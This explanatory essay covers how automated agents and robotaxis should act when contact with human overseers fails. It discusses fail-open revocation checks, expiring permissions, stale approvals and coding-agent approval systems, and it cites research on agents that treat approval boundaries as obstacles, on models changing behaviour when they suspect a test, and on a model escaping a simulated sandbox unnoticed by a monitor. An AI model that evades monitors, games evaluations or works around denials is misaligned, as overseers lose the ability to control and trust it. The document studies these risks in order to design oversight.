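Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asks the authority's server whether each certificate has been revoked. Browsers that got no answer generally accepted the certificate anyway. The Register (2012) touches on one reason with the example of a user signing in to a Wi-Fi hotspot. The hotspot may block the rest of the internet, including the revocation server, until the user has signed in. A browser that rejected every certificate it couldn't check could keep that user offline.

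An attacker who uses a stolen key to impersonate a site has to intercept the victim's traffic, and can then usually block the revocation check too. Adam Langley, a Google developer, compared such checks to a "seat-belt that snaps when you crash" in ImperialViolet (2012). They were also slow. Successful checks took a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second.

Kirk Hall made the best case for failing open in a 2017 discussion preserved in CA/Browser Forum's *Certificate lifetimes*. Even if 10% of queries got no timely answer, he argued, warnings from the other 90% would greatly improve users' security. That is true when the failures are unrelated to the attack. But the 90% is an average over all users, and an attacker who blocks the check puts all of their victims in the other 10%. Langley accepted that online checks can work against an attacker who is close to the website's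 server but not to the victim, although he thought such an attacker could simply obtain new certificates.

Firefox avoids the live query by keeping revocation data on the device. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes how the browser downloads a compressed record of all revoked certificates in the public certificate logs, updates it every 12 hours and checks it at each new connection. Blocking the authority's server therefore no longer defeats the check. Mozilla turned this on for all desktop users from Firefox 137, in 2025. The full revocation lists total about 300 MB, but the compressed version needs an average download of 300 kB a day. As CRLite took over 80% of revocation checks, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla announced that Firefox 142 would stop using OCSP for domain-validated certificates, the basic type that confirms only control of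 a web address.

Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead. Aas (2025) reports in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that the service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. Let's Encrypt had stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates in May, so every certificate containing one had expired by August.

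The main reason was privacy, because the authority could see from each query which site a visitor was opening. Aas also mentions the resources the service consumed, but not attackers who block the check. ISRG, the parent organisation of Let's Encrypt, reassured users that losing the service wouldn't break most OCSP software, because it fails open. Failing open made the service easy to retire, though it had also made the check weak against attackers. Some users still depended on OCSP, and Google's certificate authority postponed its own switch-off to 1 May 2026, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

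A utility can follow Firefox's example and give the station the remote check's data in advance. While the link is up, the control room can send a list of withdrawn permissions and the digital fingerprints of genuine firmware files. The agent could then recognise a forged file offline, although the engineer would still decide when to install a genuine one.

Stored data gets old, though. A certificate revoked just after an update may pass Firefox's check for up to 12 hours, and an attacker who blocks the updates could extend that. The agent therefore needs a maximum age for each kind of data. Some facts can't be sent ahead, such as whether someone is standing in the farmer's field when the gate is about to open.

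### Permissions that expire

An authority can also make revocation less important by issuing certificates that expire soon. Mozilla gave 398 days as the maximum lifetime when it introduced CRLite, while Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* recommends certificates that last six days. If a thief copies the key to a six-day certificate, the certificate is useless within a week, even if no revocation check works.

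Advance permissions for an agent can expire in the same way. The utility might set these limits on the relief gate.

| Limit | Relief gate | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | This gate only, at the agreed water level, confirmed by two gauges | The agent uses the permission for something else |
| Expiry | 48 hours after the last renewal | The utility withdraws the permission, but the message doesn't arrive |
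| Number of uses | Two openings | A fault opens and closes the gate all night |
| Renewal on contact | Every six hours while the link works | An outage begins just before the permission expires |

With these figures, the permission always has at least 42 hours left when the link fails, which should be longer than the worst outage the utility expects. But the agent might act on a withdrawn permission for up to 48 hours. If the farmer rents the field to campers and the utility cancels the permission when the link is already down, the agent won't receive the cancellation. A shorter expiry would protect the campers better but the town less well. If no expiry time is acceptable for both, the utility has to send someone to the station.

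A permission should be renewed only if somebody has recently confirmed the facts behind it. If a program renews it automatically whenever the link works, the expiry date shows only when the station was last online. The agent also mustn't be able to change the clock, and restarting its computer mustn't reset the count of uses.

People give up narrow scope more easily than any other limit on a permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let its coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". Python can run almost any program, so this permission has hardly any limit. In auto mode, which uses Anthropic's automated check, Claude Code suspends such broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests.

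When a permission passes through several people or systems, the limits each one sets should all apply. Tallam defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the unexpired permissions along the chain. If the utility lets the control room authorise the opening of gates 1 to 3, and the control room mistakenly authorises the agent to open gates 3 and 4, the agent may open only gate 3. If the utility's permission to the control room expires on Friday, so does the agent's.

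### Stale approvals

An approval for a single action can also go out of date. Suppose pump 2 has stopped and the canal is low. At 2 p.m. the engineer approves a restart, but the link drops before the agent acts. By 5 p.m. the canal is high and a technician has arrived to repair the pump by hand. The engineer's decision was sound at 2 p.m., but a restart could now injure the technician.

Software engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The remedy is to store the facts behind the approval with the approval itself, and have the agent recheck them just before it acts:

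- The pump and the command are exactly the ones the engineer approved.
- The pump is still stopped, and the canal is still within the range the engineer considered.
- The approval hasn't expired, and no later message has withdrawn it.
- The maintenance switch shows that nobody is working on the pump.

Unless the agent can confirm all of these, it should treat the approval as void. It may still have a conditional permission to restart the pump, but it would have to meet those conditions separately. Neither the approval nor the conditional permission should allow a restart while someone is working on the pump.

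Claude Code can refuse to run a command that another program altered after the server reviewed it, because the review didn't cover the altered version. Anthropic's *Permission modes* also states that if the user changes the permission mode during a check, Claude Code discards a verdict it wouldn't have requested in the new mode.

A language model is less reliable than ordinary code at judging whether an old approval covers a new action. Anthropic found that its automated check had missed some harmful actions by treating approval of a similar earlier action as consent. Ordinary code can compare the pump number, command and expiry time exactly, so the utility shouldn't leave that comparison to the model.

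### Who may declare that contact has failed

An operator at the station who is tired of waiting could call a slow reply an outage and skip the queue. The agent may have a similar incentive. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent optimised to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. If training rewards finished tasks, and the agent finishes more of them by giving up on calls quickly, it may learn to do so even if it has no plan to escape supervision.

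The agent's model therefore shouldn't decide whether contact has failed. A small separate program can record missed heartbeats and failed calls on both links and declare an outage only after, say, three minutes of failures on both. Neither the agent nor the operator at the station should be able to change that program or its records.

The amount of evidence needed to declare an outage should depend on what the declaration allows. If it only makes the agent more cautious, a few missed heartbeats are enough, because a false alarm does little more than delay some work. Before the agent can use a conditional permission, the program should require failures on both links and separate evidence of the danger. The water gauges should be wired directly to the station, because if they reported over the same mobile network as the backup link, interference with that network could affect both kinds of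 evidence.

If the engineer refuses to open the gate, the agent mustn't treat the refusal as an outage or call again over the mobile link hoping that no one answers. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a rule for this in Codex. After a denial, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. It can continue with a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user.

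In Claude Code's auto mode, a limit set by the user, such as "wait until I review before deploying", stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent believes the condition has been met. But the automated check rereads these limits from the conversation, so one can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. For the same reason, the utility should store the conditions for the gate outside the model's memory.

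The control room should also respond when a station goes silent. Storms cause many lost links, so staff should visit a station sooner if it goes silent on a dry, calm day than if it does so in heavy rain.

### When an emergency needs more authority

The safest general rule is that during an outage an agent may take only those actions it could take without asking while connected. Anyone who cuts the link can then stop work, but can't make the agent do anything new. A conditional permission for the relief gate breaks this rule, as does San Diego County's policy for ambulance crews who lose radio contact.

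The strongest objection to the rule is that the event that cuts the link often causes the emergency as well, as a storm does at the pumping station. The rule would then prevent the agent from acting just when the town most needs it to, in order to stop an attacker who probably doesn't exist. The objection succeeds for the relief gate, but it justifies an exception only under these conditions:

- The people who could approve the action online have approved it in advance.
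- Evidence that doesn't depend on the link shows the danger, so silence alone unlocks nothing.
- The harm would occur before a reasonable attempt to make contact could succeed.
- The damage from a mistaken or provoked action has a limit, and those who would bear it have agreed to it.
- The action can't enlarge the agent's permissions or erase the record of what it did.

Suppose an attacker jams both of the station's links. On a dry day the gate stays shut. In a real flood it opens at the level the utility and the farmer chose, so the attacker has only taken away the engineer's chance to refuse. To open the gate on a dry day, the attacker would also have to falsify two gauges, and someone with that much access to the station might be able to open it by hand.

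The firmware update can wait, so it fails the test and the strict rule should apply to it.

Hospitals have a comparable exception, often called break-glass access. In an emergency, a clinician can open a patient record outside their normal permissions but must justify it afterwards. This safeguard relies partly on the clinician's fear of discipline. An AI agent may not respond to that threat, so its exceptions need tighter limits, set in advance.

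### What coding agents do when nobody answers

The main coding agents generally refuse an action when the check meant to review it gives no answer. Claude Code denies an action if its server-side check returns no verdict. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, the agent stops, and an unattended run ends with an error. As of May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex doesn't run an action if the automated reviewer fails, returns something unreadable or takes too long. OpenAI's software sends the agent a message that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe, so the agent has less reason to abandon the action for good.

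In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 needed no review because they stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and, by default, no network access. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. If the system failed closed while the reviewer was unavailable, all 720 would stop, so the outage would block about 100 actions the reviewer would have approved for each one it would have denied. The other 93% could continue, at least until the agent needed the result of a blocked action. The sandbox therefore works much like a set of standing permissions, and choosing its limits well makes failing closed far less disruptive.

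A trivial fault can stop a lot of work. In earlier versions of Claude Code, an expired login token caused every request to the automated check to fail. Anthropic explains that auto mode then denied every action it had to check until the token was refreshed. The software now refreshes the token and retries once. The utility should look for similar faults in its own link, such as an expired certificate that cuts off forty stations on the same day.

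When no user is present, these agents mostly lose permissions. An unattended Claude Code run with no permission mode set denies anything that needs approval, unless someone has approved it in advance through a rule or a program. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, treats an instruction to ask the user as a refusal if there is no user to ask, according to Google's *Policy engine*. But unattended use has sometimes given agents more authority. Earlier versions of Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folders they worked in during unattended runs, according to a security advisory republished by Miggo, and Google has since tightened this.

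A user can also be away while the program is still open. When Claude Code's auto mode recognises a command that would delete something as important as the user's home folder, it shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody responds, it denies the command and the agent continues with other work. After three such prompts go unanswered, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message.

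Anthropic has also stopped ending unattended runs that reach the limit on repeated blocks. These runs now continue without the blocked actions, so repeated false alarms are less likely to end a long task, but the agent may keep working without something it needs.

In auto mode, Claude Code's "hard deny" rules apply regardless of the user's wishes or any exceptions, according to Anthropic. The built-in rule blocks sending private data to outsiders. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Administrators can also set deny rules that block an action before it reaches the automated check. Auto mode ignores any settings for its check that are stored in the project's own files, because otherwise a downloaded project could include its own permissions.

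Codex denies any action that its reviewer rates as a critical risk. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer examines it again and can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

These denials restrict the agent more than they restrict the computer's owner. Claude Code also has a mode that skips most checks, but deny rules still apply in that mode, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments. The firmware update at the pumping station could work similarly. No message during an outage would unlock it, even one that appeared to come from the duty engineer. The engineer would have to drive to the station and install the file in person.

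## Testing the division, reviewing offline decisions and meeting the law

Even with carefully written permissions, the utility may not know how the agent will use them in an outage. It can test this before a flood by disconnecting the agent at a planned time, with an engineer at the station who can take over.

### Deliberate outages

Unplugging the satellite dish tests only the simplest failure. The utility should run at least four tests.

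| Test | How to run it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Disconnect both links while the gate is moving | The agent leaves the gate in a position its rules allow and keeps calling |
| Slow link | Delay every reply by ten minutes | The agent acts or holds at its deadline and ignores approvals that arrive after they expire |
| Lost replies | Deliver the agent's requests but discard the answers | The agent treats each request as unanswered, and no command runs twice |
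| Many agents at once | Disconnect all forty stations, then reconnect them | The most urgent calls reach the engineer first |

The program that declares outages may miss a slow link because heartbeats still arrive. Testing with a slow link can also expose gaps in the rules. For example, the designers may not have decided what the agent should do if the engineer's refusal arrives when the gate is already opening.

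If a reply is lost, the control room can't tell whether the agent has carried out a command. Suppose the control room tells the agent to raise the gate by 10 cm. The agent does so, but its confirmation gets lost, so the control room sends the command again and the gate rises by 20 cm in total. The command "set the gate to 30 cm" is safer because repeating it changes nothing. Numbering each command also lets the agent recognise a repeat.

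The test with forty stations mainly checks whether the people can keep up. If the engineer takes three minutes to read each station's report, the last station waits about two hours. The utility can simulate most of the stations, but a real engineer should handle the calls.

A live test on a dry day won't show what heavy rain does to the gauges or the power supply. The utility can partly make up for this by disconnecting the gate motor and feeding the agent recordings from past storms, including some in which a gauge failed.

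### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Harm per offline action | Harmful offline actions divided by all offline actions |
| Needless holds | Share of holds in which acting would have been better |
| Needless escalations | Share of requests in which asking was not worth its cost |
| Answer time | Time within which 95% and 99% of requests get an answer (the 95th and 99th percentiles) |
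| Time to a harmless state | Time from losing contact until the machine can safely stay as it is |

An agent that never acts offline can't score badly on the first measure, even if it lets the town flood. The utility should therefore consider the first two measures together and also record any damage that results from holds.

The engineer's answers alone are not a fair measure of whether escalating was worthwhile. If the engineer approves 49 restarts and refuses one that would have burnt out a motor, the 49 approvals weren't necessarily a waste of time, because under the losses assumed earlier, the fifty calls cause a total loss of 50 and the one refusal avoids a loss of 100.

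Answer times look too good if the software records only completed requests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests never get an answer. The slowest answer may have taken twelve seconds, but there is no 99th percentile, because only 98% of requests were answered. The utility should also calculate the percentiles separately for storms. With only 200 requests in storms, two lie beyond the 99th percentile, so someone should investigate each of the slowest cases.

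### What 3,000 harmless trials show

Suppose the agent goes through 3,000 trials without causing harm. If its true rate of harm were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The utility can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. When a large number of trials all pass without harm, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If one trial had caused harm, the utility would need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

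This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but they may not be if outages share a cause. Suppose all forty stations lose contact in the same six storms each year. The utility would collect 3,000 station outages in twelve and a half years, but they would come from only 75 storms. If a storm that causes one station's agent to fail causes all forty to fail, the utility has only 75 independent trials. A record with no failures then supports only a failure rate below about 4% of storms, and each failure could affect every station.

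Replaying one recorded storm 3,000 times has the same weakness. The utility learns more from 300 different storms, with different gauge faults and link failures at different times. It should also start a new count of trials when it replaces the local model, because the old ones tested different software.

### Agents that recognise tests

The agent may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In one pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, adds that models sometimes change their performance depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

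An artificial scenario gives a model good reason to suspect a test, though suspicion doesn't necessarily change how it behaves. If an agent is more careful when it suspects a test, 3,000 clean tests don't establish how often it would do harm in a real outage. An agent could also mistake a real flood for a drill and open the gate more readily than it would if it knew the emergency was real.

AISI's findings concern frontier models, and the smaller model on a station's computer may be worse at recognising tests. The utility can check whether being told of a test changes the agent's choices by running the same scenario with and without a message that calls it a drill. Matching choices would be reassuring, though the agent might have recognised both runs as tests. Cutting the real link without notice and replaying real gauge data, with its noise and gaps, would give the agent fewer clues.

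The most direct check is to compare the agent's decisions in tests with its decisions in real outages. If the agent holds in 30% of decisions in simulated storms but 10% in similar real ones, the utility should treat the simulated results as unreliable until it can explain the difference. A simple program that opens the gate at a fixed water level can't recognise a test, which is another reason to use one as the last safeguard.

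### Reporting when contact returns

In San Diego County, ambulance crews who lose radio contact and treat a patient without the usual order must report verbally to a hospital as soon as they can make voice contact. They must then send the county a form within 24 hours. The verbal report helps the hospital take over the patient's care, and the form gives the county a record to examine later. The county's Emergency Medical Services Office also uses the policy to record areas with a weak signal and to make communications more reliable.

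An agent's first report should likewise contain only what the engineer needs immediately, such as the water level, the gate's position, any unfinished action and the next deadline. The full record can follow within a day and should include the gauge readings, the agent's risk estimates, the permissions it used and every attempt to make contact.

San Diego requires crews to report what they did under the exception, so a crew that held back has nothing to report. An agent should report its holds as well as its actions, because a needless hold may otherwise go unnoticed, for example if the agent left a pump off all night and the canal happened not to overflow.

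Reviewers should compare the agent's account with records it can't change, such as the gate motor's electricity use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

One of AISI's experiments, described by 凤凰网科技, shows that a list of actions may reveal little. Researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model's safeguards were switched off and it had been told to escape, so the 45% rate doesn't measure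 how often a deployed agent would hide something. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

### Why reviewers need a random sample

Reviewers with little time will start with the decisions the agent marked as doubtful, and they can miss most of its errors if they stop there. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions during outages and marks 50 as doubtful. Ten of those 50 are wrong, and so are 19 of the other 950. Reviewing only the doubtful decisions would miss 19 of the 29 errors, or nearly two-thirds. It would also leave the utility believing that the agent reliably marks its mistakes as doubtful.

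A random sample of 100 confident decisions would contain two errors on average. Since each sampled decision represents 9.5 confident ones, the reviewers would estimate about 19 errors in total. H2T2 refers some confident cases at random for the same reason, but only while the link is up. A sample of this size has about a 12% chance of containing no errors, so the utility should combine samples from several storms before it relies on the result.

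Separate software should draw the sample after the outage, so the agent can't predict which decisions someone will check. The sample should include holds as well as actions. Reviewers should first judge each decision on the information the agent had at the time, without learning the outcome. Opening the gate may have been right even if the rain stopped ten minutes later and the farmer lost a crop unnecessarily. A person should review every opening of the relief gate, because that action is too serious for sampling.

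### Moving an action to another class

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles, withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on the state's freeways in November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that robotaxis had driven through construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the US, where it had offered it in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

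The DMV can impose such a restriction when a severe injury is substantially likely to occur before it can finish investigating. To have the restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has fixed the problem. Withdrawing a permission therefore takes less evidence than restoring it. This is sensible if the company can do without the permission for a while, as Waymo can do without freeways.

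The same approach would suit the pump restart. If the agent restarts a pump while a technician is working on it, the utility should move restarts to the class that always needs an answer until it has fixed and retested the agent. To restore the permission, the utility can have the agent record its own choice before the engineer makes each decision. If the engineer approves 300 restarts that the agent would also have chosen, and none does harm, the record is evidence that the risk of harm is below about 1%, the threshold calculated earlier for restarting without asking. The restarts would need to come from many different storms.

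The relief gate needs more care, because withdrawing the agent's permission to open it can flood the town. If clogged gauges cause the agent to open the gate needlessly, the utility should add a different type of gauge and station an engineer at the gate until it has tested the change. If reviews show that the engineer's answers never change what the agent does in some routine case, and the outcomes are good, the utility might loosen the rules and give the agent standing permission for that case.

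### What California requires

The California DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Some took effect immediately and others would follow in stages, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that robotaxis must still meet the separate requirements of the California Public Utilities Commission.

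California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the adopted rules for commercial service. Since 1 July 2026, companies must certify that their staff answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Officials near a car must be able to reach staff just as quickly through a voice device. Staff must know the vehicle's situation and be able to immobilise it, have it move as directed or let an official move it. These duties cover vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds.

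The new limit addresses the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout, but it applies only to calls from officials. Article 3.8 sets no limit on how long a car may wait for its own remote assistant, and that wait is what left cars standing at dark signals.

Emergency officials can also declare a zone that driverless vehicles must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to send that instruction to its fleet, but the rule sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A car that has lost its connection can't receive the instruction, so in a network failure the zone may still have cars in it even if the company meets its deadline.

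Companies must describe their backup arrangements and what the vehicle can do by itself if the link is lost or degraded. They must also use a redundant communications network. If the driving system fails, the vehicle must be able to stop safely, and the company must explain how the vehicle will move clear of traffic where practicable and keep operating until it reaches a suitable place. This favours a fail-operational design, though "where practicable" still allows the vehicle to stop in its lane.

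California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the rules for remote staff, and Article 3.8 extends them to commercial service. Under the January 2026 draft of Article 3.7, remote assistants need a driving licence and may answer only the types of request for which they have trained and qualified. Remote drivers also need a recent record without serious violations. Companies must explain how they set the number of assistants available, but the draft sets no minimum ratio.

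The draft also requires companies to give the DMV the average and maximum latency between vehicle and assistant, and to describe how they tested that their operations can cope with that latency. The maximum is useful, because most of the companies that answered Senator Markey didn't give one, but it doesn't show how often delays come close to it.

#### Reports on immobilised vehicles

Companies in commercial service must report immobilised vehicles every quarter. California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025) has fields for the length of each stop, the attempts to move the vehicle and whether it blocked an emergency response. These details would help a city estimate the harm each stop caused, which it can't do from Waymo's published figures for the blackout.

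However, the definition leaves out many harmful stops. Under the January draft, a stop counts only if the car can't continue driving itself and a person has to intervene. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says this includes driving by someone at the scene or remotely. In more than 96% of the recorded stops in the San Francisco blackout, the car later drove on by itself, so roughly 1,500 stops would not appear in the reports, even if the car had blocked a junction while it waited for an answer.

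The form also has a code for incidents with several vehicles. The January draft applies it to vehicles from one company that block lanes at the same time within 50 metres of each other. The code would identify a cluster at one junction but could miss a stoppage like Wuhan's, in which cars stopped all over the city. The DMV could still detect such a stoppage by comparing the times of the reports.

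The DMV also replaced reports of "disengagements", which covered every time a test vehicle left autonomous mode, with reports of system failures. It found that disengagement reports gave no meaningful safety insight because they included routine and precautionary interventions. The change should make serious faults easier to find. But the new reports don't include the number of requests for remote help, so outsiders still can't calculate how often cars escalate or how often remote assistants give wrong answers.

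### Draft rules in China and at the United Nations

China has a draft mandatory standard for automated driving, not yet binding, that would reportedly require a vehicle to handle the situation safely by itself when remote assistance fails. That would address the apparent cause of the Wuhan stoppage more directly than California's rules do, but its effect will depend on whether the final text accepts a stop in a fast lane as safe handling.

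The United Nations regulation on automated driving is not yet in force either. A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote in June. Countries then have six months to object, so the regulation couldn't take effect before about the start of 2027, even if the forum adopted it in June.

The proposed UN guidance described earlier lists stopping in the lane as one example of a minimal risk condition. A company could therefore meet the general requirement to reach such a condition and still need to show that stopping in the lane is safe on a particular road. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the 1958 agreement that makes UN vehicle regulations binding, so robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan will remain subject to national and local rules.
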